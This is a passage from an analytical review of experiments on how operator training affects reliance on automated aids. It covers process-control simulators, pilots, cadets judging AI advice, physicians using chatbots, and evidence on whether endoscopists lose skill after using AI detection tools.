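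The researchers' conclusion depends on a statistical interaction, meaning that the gap in performance between practised and novel faults differed between groups. Drilled students did better on practised faults than on novel ones, while students with the combined training did slightly better on novel ones. But drill can produce this pattern by improving performance on practised faults, without harming performance on novel ones, and that improvement accounts for most of the pattern here.

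Even the difference at six weeks rests on very few diagnoses. Each student faced three novel faults in that test. The drill group got 18 out of 39 diagnoses wrong, and the combined group got 15 out of 42 wrong. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large no more than 5 per cent of the time. Burkolter and colleagues also reported results at the 10 per cent level because they worried about missing real effects in such small groups. The interaction for diagnosis times was significant at the 5 per cent level, but the one for diagnostic errors was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

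Drilled students also had more practice, doing five exercises on each fault while the others did three. This was partly the point of the comparison, since drill fits more repetitions into the same time. But drilled students may have done better on practised faults because of the extra practice rather than because they followed fixed steps.

It is also unclear how the combined training would have helped. During the later tests, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked students whether a reading was normal and where it was heading. The three groups scored about the same, even though one had practised similar questions. All the scores were low, so the questions may have been too hard to reveal a difference. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that the extra training improved situation awareness.

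The drill group reported the most mental effort during training, 69 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 51 for the combined group and 48 for emphasis shift alone. This suggests that drilling is not mindless. Drilled students were not significantly more or less confident than the others that they could manage the system.

### Learning from mistakes

Kluge and colleagues used the same simulator to compare drill with error training, in which trainees explore a system and treat their mistakes as useful. The participants were 38 apprentices at a German telecommunications company. The drill group had worksheets that listed what to do about each fault. The error-training group had worksheets with questions about which part of the system was affected and what needed fixing, and posters with reminders that errors were a natural part of learning. Here too, the drill group did five exercises on each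 fault and the error-training group did three.

Nine weeks later, without any practice in between, the apprentices faced three practised and three novel faults. The published regression implies that the drilled apprentices correctly diagnosed about 65 per cent of the practised faults, compared with about 27 per cent for those with error training. The two groups did not differ significantly in diagnosing the novel faults, and overall the apprentices diagnosed only a third of these correctly.

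Apprentices who scored high on a test of general mental ability gained the most from drill when diagnosing practised faults, while those with low scores did about equally well with either method. The researchers had expected drill to be most useful to less able trainees, who might need more structure. The finding is evidence against the simple claim that drills hold back people who can think for themselves.

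The two methods may still differ in how well they prepare operators for novel faults. With 38 apprentices, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference, and studies of simpler tasks have found that error training helps people adapt. All the drilled apprentices came from one training centre and all the others from another, so differences between the centres may have affected the results. The error-training group also had a manual containing the full instructions, and the researchers suspected that some of its members may have looked up the answers instead of exploring.

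### Teaching rules or teaching the system

Neither of these experiments compared a group taught how the system worked with a group taught only what to do. Drawing on an earlier review, Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000) list four ways to teach people to find faults: explaining the theory behind the system, letting trainees practise on faults, guiding them in using their knowledge of the system, and guiding them in using rules. Instructors often mix these methods.

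In *Adaptability of Training in Simulated Process Control* (2007), the same three researchers, Hockey, Sauer and Wastell, compared knowledge with rules directly. They gave two groups six hours of training on CAMS. One group's training emphasised how the system worked, and the other's emphasised procedures. Both groups then ran the simulation for three hours, with loud noise during the middle hour.

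The group that had learned how the system worked controlled it better, especially when the faults were unfamiliar or complex. *The effects of heuristic rule training on operator performance* (Sauer, Burkolter and colleagues, 2008) reports that this kind of training had also improved people's mental models, as measured by what they could explain about the system. The 2007 experiment is therefore the closest of these studies to a direct test of the critics' first two premises, and it supports both, since people who learned mainly procedures understood the system less well and coped less well with unfamiliar faults.

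But people who had learned procedures did better on lower-priority tasks and were less affected by the noise. Real emergencies are often noisy, and operators still have to keep up with minor tasks. Trainers can teach procedures without much repetition, so the experiment is stronger evidence about leaving out explanation than about drilling.

Sauer and colleagues added general rules of thumb, which they called heuristics, to training in procedures instead of replacing the procedures. Thirty-nine trainee operators from Swiss chemical companies all learned to handle five CAMS faults by following set procedures. About half also spent 25 minutes on six heuristics, including not to confuse one fault with another and to act even if the situation was unfamiliar. The other trainees spent that time learning how the European space programme selects astronauts.

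All the trainees learned the same procedures, but knowing the heuristics as well improved their diagnosis of both practised and novel faults. A week later, trainees who knew the heuristics misdiagnosed 30 per cent of practised faults, compared with 48 per cent for those who did not. For novel faults, the figures were 44 and 58 per cent.

The heuristics helped trainees judge faults better without improving their mental models, as far as the researchers could tell. On a 21-point test of how the system worked, trainees with the heuristics averaged 9.6 and the others 10.4. An operator can therefore judge a fault better without understanding the system any better, perhaps by checking more carefully before deciding. The critics' second premise is too strong if it means that only a richer mental model can improve judgement.

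The heuristics also had drawbacks. Trainees who used them felt more tired, and on the most complex faults they let the cabin drift outside its limits for 21.6 per cent of the time, compared with 16.3 per cent for trainees who had learned only procedures. On these faults, the experimenters had disabled both the repair facility and the control that a trainee would most naturally use. If the cabin was getting too warm, for example, he could not switch on the cooler and had to let in more cold nitrogen. The procedure-only group did better even though they could not follow any procedure in the usual way. The heuristics group may have done worse because they were concentrating on diagnosis and had less attention left for the cabin.

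### How unfamiliar were the faults?

The novel faults in these experiments were new to the trainees but would not necessarily have baffled an expert. During the tests, Burkolter's students had a manual that described the symptoms and remedies of all 16 possible faults, including those they had not practised. Sauer's trainees also had a fault-finding guide. Much of their work was matching what they saw on the screen to the right page.

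The operators at Three Mile Island searched for the right procedure too, but none existed for their situation. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, expect this problem to grow in aviation. They argue that advanced aircraft have too many possible states for anyone to write a checklist for each. Experiments that provide a procedure for every fault may therefore underestimate the difficulty drilled operators would have without one.

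The 2018 flight experiment somewhat supports this suspicion. Its pilots had no procedure for landing with uneven thrust, and the difference between the two groups was much larger than any difference on novel faults in the CAMS experiments. But the participants, tasks and training also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

The CAMS trainees were also far from expert at routine work. Six weeks after training, Burkolter's drilled students misdiagnosed a third of the faults they had practised. The Army's critics worried about people who perform their drills well and mistake this for readiness, and a few hours of training do not produce such people. Casner's pilots were much closer to that description, but he had no comparable pilots who had trained differently. None of these experiments compared experienced operators after years of different training, which is the comparison an airline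 or an army would most want.

There is also less independent evidence than the number of studies suggests. The four CAMS experiments used the same simulator, and Jürgen Sauer was an author of all of them. Research on pilots is more varied, but Hancock and colleagues judged it impossible to combine the results statistically in a formal meta-analysis.

### Weak judgement without off-loading

Whether drills leave operators with a poor understanding of the system depends on what the drills replace. In the experiment by Hockey and colleagues, trainees who learned procedures understood the system less well than those who learned how it worked. But Kluge and colleagues tested their apprentices' knowledge, including how the parts of the system affected one another. The drilled apprentices scored slightly but not significantly higher than those given error training, so trainees who explore a complex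 system for themselves do not necessarily understand it better.

The second premise, that operators with thin mental models judge the machine's output poorly, has reasonable support if it means only that understanding usually helps. The pilots who had variable practice seem to have used what they knew about uneven thrust, and Hockey's trainees handled unfamiliar faults better if they understood the system. Surprise, fatigue and the habit of checking before deciding also matter. Operators with good mental models can still misjudge a fault, and a simple rule can sometimes help an operator with a thin model get it right.

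These results are not yet evidence of cognitive off-loading. The CAMS controllers ran the cabin automatically, but the researchers describe no program that diagnosed the fault for the trainee to confirm, so a wrong diagnosis was the trainee's own mistake. In the 2018 experiment, the pilots' loss of control did not result from accepting a computer's advice either.

An operator who cannot handle a situation may even override an automatic system that is responding correctly. In 2009, a Colgan Air flight stalled and crashed at Clarence Center, New York. According to *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity*, the crew wrongly pulled back on the controls and overrode an automatic safety system. Like Casner's pilots in the simulator, they had misjudged an unexpected event.

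To study how drills affect off-loading, researchers would have to give operators an automated diagnosis that is sometimes wrong. They could add one to CAMS, train one group by drill and another by a different method, and record who checks the readings before accepting the computer's answer. They would also need to test how well each trainee can diagnose the same fault alone. A trainee who checks the readings carefully may still accept a wrong answer because they cannot tell a leaking valve from a blocked one. If a trainee can tell them apart but never checks, they have off-loaded the diagnosis to the computer.

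## Whether training changes how far operators rely on automation

Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology studied reliance on automation with a modified form of AutoCAMS, a simulation based on the CAMS life-support system. An automated aid in the simulation sounds an alarm when something in the cabin breaks, names the fault and recommends what to do. The aid is usually right, but the experimenters decide when it is wrong, so they can see whether a trainee checks a diagnosis before accepting it and whether the trainee accepts a wrong one.

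### How researchers measure reliance

The Berlin simulator hides most readings, such as tank levels and flow rates, until the trainee clicks on them, and each one disappears again after ten seconds. The computer logs every click, so the experimenters know which readings he opened. Verifying most diagnoses takes two to four readings, and his score is the share of those he opened before ordering the repair. For example, if the aid reports a blocked oxygen valve and he needs the flow rate and the tank level to rule out a leak, he scores 1 for opening both, 0.5 for opening one, and 0 for accepting the diagnosis without opening either.

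Reliance on the alarm needs a different measure. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, counted how many readings people opened in the two minutes before each fault, when the aid showed nothing wrong. Someone who relied entirely on the alarm would have no reason to open any. They also made the aid miss some faults and misdiagnose another, to count omission and commission errors.

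A low checking score does not always mean complacency. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe an experiment with 56 engineering students, most of whom used some version of an automated decision aid. Over time these students opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, but still opened more than 90 per cent of the essential ones. They had learned to check efficiently, but a score based on all the useful readings would have made them look complacent.

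Counting wrong answers can overstate reliance on automation, because some people would have been wrong without any advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with lay people recruited online, and measured over-reliance as the share of questions they got wrong when the AI was also wrong. When participants saw only the AI's answer, this share was 66 per cent for tutors and 75.5 per cent for lay people. These figures include mistakes that had nothing to do with the AI, but a control group that saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer errors on the same kind of question.

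The Berlin group reduced this problem by first training people to diagnose faults by hand. In one experiment, students practised on seven faults for about four hours and had to pass a 45-minute test before taking part. If these students accepted a wrong diagnosis, it was probably not because they lacked skill.

### Practising with an aid that fails

Bahner and colleagues recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who had not followed the instructions. The experimenters warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to check it. The aid then handled all ten training faults correctly for half the students and missed two of the ten for the other half. The experimenter told this second group which faults they had detected.

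Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the last.

| Measure | Warned only | Warned and trained with missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid showed no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Students who overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Students who overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
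| Relevant readings opened before accepting a diagnosis | About 60% | About 60% |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Students who had experienced missed alarms watched the system more closely and were much more likely to notice the first fault that the aid missed. But they checked its diagnoses no more carefully than the other students and were just as likely to follow the wrong one.

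Bahner and colleagues report the opposite result from an earlier experiment by the same group, in which trainees had experienced wrong diagnoses instead of missed alarms. Those trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely while the aid was silent. In both experiments, trainees seem to have learned to distrust only the function that had failed. A trainer who wants operators to check everything would therefore have to demonstrate each kind of failure. This may not hold for every system, since Bahner and colleagues also cite a 1996 study by Muir and Moray in which distrust spread from one function to another.

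The students who had only been warned also improved quickly. After the aid missed its first fault, the share who overlooked the next one was almost as low as in the other group. They had apparently learned from one missed alarm during the task what the other students learned in training. A missed alarm does no harm in a laboratory, but the first one in a chemical plant might cause an accident, so it is better for operators to encounter it in training.

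These groups were very small, and the 18 per cent in the table represents two people. The large difference at the first missed fault is still unlikely to be due to chance. The similar rates of commission error are weaker evidence, because an experiment this small could easily have missed a moderate benefit from training.

### The effect of an early failure

The second experiment that Manzey and colleagues describe was larger, with 88 engineering students. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) had already reported its main results. The experimenters told all the students to check every diagnosis. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis of the session was wrong. The aid then gave each student either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. The table shows how many students followed that final diagnosis.

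| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | No early failure | Early failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 | 2 of 44 |

The overall difference is statistically significant, and Manzey and colleagues concluded that direct experience of failures may effectively counter automation bias. But nearly all the difference comes from the shorter session. In the longer session, after 20 correct diagnoses, three students who had not experienced an early failure made the error, compared with two who had. These numbers are too small to show that the benefit had faded. However, the longer session is closer to real work, where an aid may go months without a failure, and it provides hardly any evidence that experiencing an early failure reduces errors.

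The effect on checking was more durable. Throughout the longer, two-hour session, students who had experienced an early failure opened more of the essential readings than the others did (97.4 per cent compared with 92 per cent), and they did not take significantly longer to decide.

The students' trust fell sharply after the early failure and then slowly recovered. Manzey and colleagues estimated that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one wrong one. The students kept checking even as their trust returned, so an employer who only asks operators how much they trust a machine may misjudge how carefully they check it.

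The early failure happened during the work session, so this was not strictly a test of training. An instructor could easily stage the same failure, although trainees might take it less seriously if they knew it was staged.

### Looking without seeing

Eleven of the 88 students followed the final wrong diagnosis. Six had not opened all the readings they needed, but the other five had. The simulation stopped as soon as a student made a decision, and the experimenters then asked what he had seen. Four of the five could not report it correctly. Three of them said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the diagnosis were right, when it was much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he could not clearly explain why he had followed it.

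The experiment with 56 students had already suggested something similar. Eighteen of them followed a wrong diagnosis, and 11 of these had opened every essential reading. Students who noticed the mistake spent longer on the readings that did not fit, while those who missed it moved on as quickly as usual. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". The students kept doing the check they had learned but stopped paying attention to the results.

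Drilling operators in checking the machine may not remedy automation bias, because an operator can open the right readings in the right order without comparing them with the diagnosis. A Patriot operator could likewise query a track and hardly notice the answer.

These results do not show that drilling causes the problem, because all the students had learned to check in much the same way. People taught differently might also have stopped paying attention after a run of correct diagnoses. To find out, researchers would have to vary how people learn the check.

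How thoroughly people check automation also depends on how much effort checking takes. In the experiment with 56 students, participants checked simple faults almost completely but the most complex ones less thoroughly. For complex faults, they had to adjust the system and observe its response as well as open readings. The students most likely to skip the adjustment were those whose aid carried out the whole repair once they approved it. They never had to operate the controls after a diagnosis, and seem to have become less willing to do so beforehand.

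### Can training prevent automation bias?

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review that Manzey co-wrote, concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This seems to conflict with his experiments, in which experiencing failures reduced both kinds of error.

The review's conclusion is consistent with the Berlin results if "prevented" means eliminated. Two of the students who had trained with missed alarms still overlooked the first fault that the aid missed, and two who had experienced an early wrong diagnosis followed another one later. The conclusion about instructions also fits the Berlin results well, because the experimenters told every student to check the aid and many still did not. But the review's conclusion is too strong if it means that training makes no difference. Training can apparently reduce these errors, at least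 for a few hours, but an employer should not rely on it as the only safeguard.

The size of the reduction in practice is harder to estimate. Manzey and colleagues report that 21 per cent of people followed a wrong diagnosis in one of the group's earlier experiments and 75 per cent did in another, even though the simulated task was much the same. If small changes in an experiment can make that much difference, we can infer little about the rates in a control room from the rates among students.

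Operators of very reliable automation may need this training most. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin quote a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Operators of a reliable system seldom experience a failure, so they learn from ordinary work that they don't need to check it. Training reinforces this if the simulator's automation never fails either.

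### Cadets and civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin looked at a different kind of training. In May 2025 they surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, and compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries, of a similar age, who had attended university. Participants had a few seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

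In the easier rounds, where people could see everything they needed, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent for the public. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI. They estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets would follow it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent.

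Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' education may have helped, including what West Point teaches them about AI, but acknowledge that they cannot prove this. Cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, which selects its students. The researchers also surveyed the public in 2022, three years before they surveyed the cadets and before most people had used a chatbot. People who knew more about AI were not significantly less likely to follow wrong advice, which casts some doubt on the idea that lessons about AI made the difference.

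The cadets were also better at the task, correctly identifying 77 per cent of aircraft in the practice rounds compared with 52 per cent for the public. The public did hardly better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds per person give only a rough measure of ability.

One result does suggest that the cadets thought about the source of the advice. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still being tested. The difference among the public was negligible. The cadets' response is sensible if the description is accurate, but an army could mislead its officers by overstating how well it has tested a system. Patriot's crews had trusted their system partly because the Army encouraged them to.

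### Physicians and other experts

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of how physicians who had studied AI responded to bad advice from a chatbot. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70 per cent of each group consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician.

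Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored an average of 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 per cent for those who received the planted errors. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by an average of about 23 percentage points.

Trust in the chatbot may not account for the whole 23-point gap, because the comparison group received correct advice on the same three cases, which presumably raised its scores. A physician who recognised and ignored every planted error would still have had to solve those cases without help. The study would have needed a third group with no chatbot to separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice.

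The trial also cannot show whether the course worked, because every physician had taken it. It shows only that physicians still made errors after 20 hours of instruction. Those without the course might have done worse, or about the same.

A later trial changed what physicians saw instead of how they were taught. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that 72 physicians with AI training reviewed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, again with errors planted in three. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light showing how reliable its recommendation was. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the others. But the light's colour came from ratings by three other language models, so some physicians may have relied on those models instead of thinking harder about the case.

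Evidence from schools is more encouraging. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a two-hour workshop changed how middle-school students used a chatbot in a science task, at least in the short term. It recommends judging such lessons by what students do as well as what they say, because students who know how to question an explanation may not think to do so when a chatbot sounds confident.

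Professional experience seems to offer some protection against wrong automated advice. In a study summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

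This result gives some support to the critics' premise that people who judge poorly are more likely to defer. The groups scored almost the same when the suggestions were right, and the difference in skill became clear only when the suggestions were wrong. But even the very experienced radiologists misclassified more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Experience was not randomly assigned, and the study does not show whether the radiologists had learned by repetition.

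Pilots make similar errors. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice on the wings or the tail. Both aids tested improved the pilots' decisions when the aids were accurate and worsened them when the aids were inaccurate, although the pilots could feel from the aircraft's movements that something was wrong. An inaccurate aid did more harm when it recommended an action than when it only reported where the ice was.

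### Teaching too much distrust

Training that emphasises failures could make operators reject correct advice, and with a reliable machine this can cost more than better checking gains.

Automation also usually fails much more often in training than at work. Bahner's trainees saw the aid miss two faults out of ten. A trainee who took that rate as typical would be far too suspicious of an alarm that misses one fault in a thousand. But if automation failed as rarely in training as it does at work, most trainees would never see a failure. Instructors probably have to stage more failures than is realistic and then tell trainees the real failure rate.

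Even short lessons can reduce trust in AI. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people played the part of a language model in training, while 133 others received a different lesson. The role-play group scored higher on knowledge of AI afterwards, but average trust ratings fell by similar amounts in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 with the role play and from 4.91 to 4.54 without it. Both lessons discussed AI's limitations, which may explain the drop. If so, hearing about failures can lower trust whether or not people understand the system better. Lower trust is an improvement for those who trusted AI too much, but the ratings don't measure whether they will now reject good advice.

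The Berlin experiments are fairly reassuring on this point. Students who had experienced an early failure were more cautious and opened more readings, but they took no longer to reach a decision. Those who had trained with missed alarms did not become suspicious of the aid's diagnoses, but they did open about a third more readings while nothing was wrong. An operator with other work to do might not be able to spare the attention for these extra checks.

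West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did, but rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4 per cent of trials compared with 45.1 per cent for the public. Kahn and colleagues inferred that reducing one kind of error does not automatically change the other.

These figures may overstate how often people rejected good advice. Kahn and colleagues write that they analysed only trials in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer. But if 702 people each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, there would be only about 1,560 trials with AI advice. The analysis includes 1,592, which suggests it also covers trials in which the AI agreed with the person. Someone who was right the first time and kept their answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. The comparison of wrong advice avoids this problem because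 it counts only people who switched to a wrong answer.

A better test would record, before and after training, how often people reject correct advice that contradicts their own judgement. Otherwise, a course that makes people distrust all advice could look like a success.

### The missing comparison

No known experiment has trained one group by rote drill and another to exercise judgement, then measured how much each relied on an automated aid. The central step in the critics' argument, that drills make operators rely more on automation, is therefore untested.

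Burkolter and colleagues compared drill with other kinds of training, but their students had no automated diagnosis to rely on. The Berlin group's students had one, but they had all learned fault diagnosis the same way.

The Berlin results weaken the critics' argument somewhat. The students had practised diagnosis by hand, and those in the 88-person experiment had passed a test of it, yet some still followed wrong diagnoses. Experiencing a failure reduced their errors even though it gave them little further practice in diagnosis. How far people rely on a machine therefore seems to depend at least partly on what they have seen it do, however they were trained. A flawless simulator might make crews equally complacent whether they drill on it or practise varied scenarios.

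Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by training four groups of operators. Two would learn by drill and two through varied problems, and one group in each pair would train with an aid that sometimes failed. If the critics are right, the drilled groups should check the aid less and follow more of its wrong diagnoses, even when they diagnose faults equally well without it. If the aid's failures matter more, the main difference should be between operators who saw it fail and those who did not.

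Such an experiment would need far more people than the Berlin group used. A wrong diagnosis surprises each participant only once, so each provides little more than a single yes-or-no result. Suppose 20 per cent of drilled trainees would follow the wrong diagnosis, compared with 10 per cent of the others. Researchers would then need about 200 people trained by each method to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent level. An experiment that used checking scores instead would need fewer participants, because every diagnosis adds to the scores, but it would miss trainees who look at the right readings without taking them in.

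## Skill loss through disuse as a rival explanation

An operator who judges a machine's output badly after ten years of supervising it may have been trained well. On a rival account, judgement declines through disuse because the automation does the work, and it would decline in much the same way whether the operator had learned by drill or from varied scenarios. Bainbridge's process operator had learned his job by doing it, but his timing got worse while a computer made the adjustments.

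Poor judgement in someone who works with automation can have several causes, though. Suppose three operators accept the software's report of a blocked valve when the real fault is a leak. The plant's records would show the same mistake for each of them. The oldest could have recognised the leak ten years ago but no longer can. This is deskilling, the loss of a skill a person once had. The second, a recent recruit, never learned to recognise leaks because the software was already diagnosing them when he arrived. The third could still find the leak by opening two readings, but he has stopped bothering.

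Deskilling is the easiest of these to detect, at least in principle. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, points out that an earlier assessment shows what the person used to be able to do. A recruit has no earlier assessment to compare against.

The psychologist Gary Klein, whose work on adaptive teams Hawley and colleagues drew on, described three ways automated aids weaken expertise. An aid can disable experts, for instance by hiding the information they would use or by leaving them no occasion to use their skill. It can slow learners, who see the answer without working it out. It can also teach passivity, so that people wait for a recommendation even when they could form their own view. These roughly match the three operators, and all of them can affect people who did not learn by drill.

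To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to test operators who had learned the job in different ways. They would test them without the aid, both before it is introduced and after they have used it for some time. Drilled operators should already do worse on novel faults in the first test if drills are to blame. If disuse is to blame, both groups should start level and then decline, while similar operators who keep working by hand should not. Researchers could also distinguish a lost skill from an unused one by giving operators a good reason to try. Those who still have the skill but have stopped looking for faults should recover at once, while those who have lost it will need practice.

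### Airline pilots without their computers

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports a simulator test of 16 working Boeing 747 pilots. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, mostly in aircraft with navigation computers. The researchers took away different parts of the automation and recorded what went wrong.

The pilots' hand-flying skills held up fairly well. Without the autopilot or the display that tells pilots which way to steer, they strayed more than 300 feet from 10 per cent of their assigned altitudes while approaching the airport area, compared with 2 per cent on autopilot. The difference was not statistically significant. Only two of the 16 pilots said they practised flying this way at least sometimes.

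The pilots had much more trouble when they had to navigate by radio beacons. All but one tuned the beacon correctly, so they had not forgotten how to work the equipment. But seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, three went below the published minimum height, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Four read an altitude aloud from the chart and then failed to descend to it. Only one pilot completed the exercise without error.

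The researchers also switched off the system that announces instrument failures, then made some instruments fail. The pilots nearly always remarked that something was wrong. But when the altimeter lagged, five pilots never checked another altimeter and left their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading in the cockpit was false, 15 pilots followed the readings until the stall warning went off, and half the group set it off at least four times.

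One would expect roughly this result from disuse, because the computers had taken over navigating and fault-finding as well as steering. Casner and colleagues compared their results with a 1971 experiment in which newly trained pilots did no flying for four months. Those pilots kept their hand-eye skills but got significantly worse at recalling procedures and recognising abnormal situations.

But nobody had tested the 16 airline pilots earlier in their careers. All of them remembered thorough training in radio navigation and none had practised it lately, so skill loss is the most likely explanation for their navigational errors. They may never have been good at diagnosing strange instrument readings, though. Three of them remembered little training in it, and the other 13 may have practised only easy cases.

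Seven pilots said their airline's refresher training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the failures no better than the other nine. This counts against disuse as the whole explanation, because some practice should have helped. Casner and colleagues suggested that airlines may practise only a few familiar failures, which is close to the critics' complaint about drills. With so few pilots, however, the researchers could easily have missed a real benefit.

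Some of the pilots may have had the skills but not used them. An experimenter asked each pilot about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose thoughts drifted from the flight more frequently made more navigational errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off the stall warning more often (0.76). Casner and colleagues inferred that pilots who stop following what the computer does may lose their skills. But the researchers measured the daydreaming and the errors on the same day, so it may also be that inattentive pilots simply make more mistakes.

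### Doctors before and after an AI aid

The study of endoscopists that Cash and colleagues cited does compare people's unaided work before and after the aid arrived. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. The tool marks possible growths on the doctor's screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The researchers measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

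In the three months before the tool arrived, doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations they did with the tool switched off. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had certainly had the chance to learn the skill.

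Once a centre had the tool, the date of the examination determined whether the tool was on. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on neglected risks of AI, mentions this random assignment when it presents the study as evidence of deskilling. But the months before the tool arrived differed from the months after in other ways, and the random assignment does not control for those differences.

Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, doing nearly twice as many examinations in the later period. The doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. The biggest drops in detection came at the two centres with the highest starting rates, as would happen if those rates had been high partly by chance. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which lists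 the published criticisms, adds that neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly.

With the tool switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, which was also lower than the 28.4 per cent before they had the tool. This raises another doubt about skill loss, because losing unaided skill would not obviously lower the rate with the tool on. Changes in the patients or the pace of work may have lowered the rates both with and without the tool, although the drop from 28.4 to 25.3 per cent could be due to chance.

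The doctors had probably not lost much practice either. They did 648 unaided examinations in the later period, not counting the first 100 examinations at each centre after the tool arrived. People with decades of experience are unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like when they are still doing about half their examinations without help. Budzyń and colleagues suspected that the doctors had become less motivated and less focused when the tool was off. If so, they still had the skill but were not fully using it, which is closer to Klein's passivity than to deskilling, despite the study's title.

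Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, preferred to call the change "skill reallocation". They suggested that doctors with a reliable tool may spend less effort scanning each frame for growths and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do next. They considered this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the tool is off or wrong. Budzyń and two of his co-authors replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not settle the matter.

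Two other studies did not find a decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without an AI tool, then with one, then without it again. The table shows the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

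| Doctors | Before the tool | With the tool | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after the tool was removed than before it was introduced. The figures for experienced doctors are still consistent with a modest loss of skill, but probably not with one as large as in Poland, if the two ways of counting growths are comparable.

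Pedersen and colleagues thought timing might explain the difference. The Polish doctors were alternating between working with and without the tool, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it, so the effect might be temporary. A loss that disappears once doctors stop using the tool seems more like inattention than forgetting. But the Norwegian doctors did an average of 117 examinations each in the final phase, and could have relearned a lost skill while doing them.

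A Japanese study makes the timing explanation less convincing. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed doctors at a centre that had installed a tool in half its examination rooms. The doctors alternated between the two kinds of room for three years, much as the Polish doctors had for three months, and their unaided detection rate did not decline. Those who had been best at finding adenomas improved. The study covered only one centre, and the researchers matched similar patients instead of assigning them at random.

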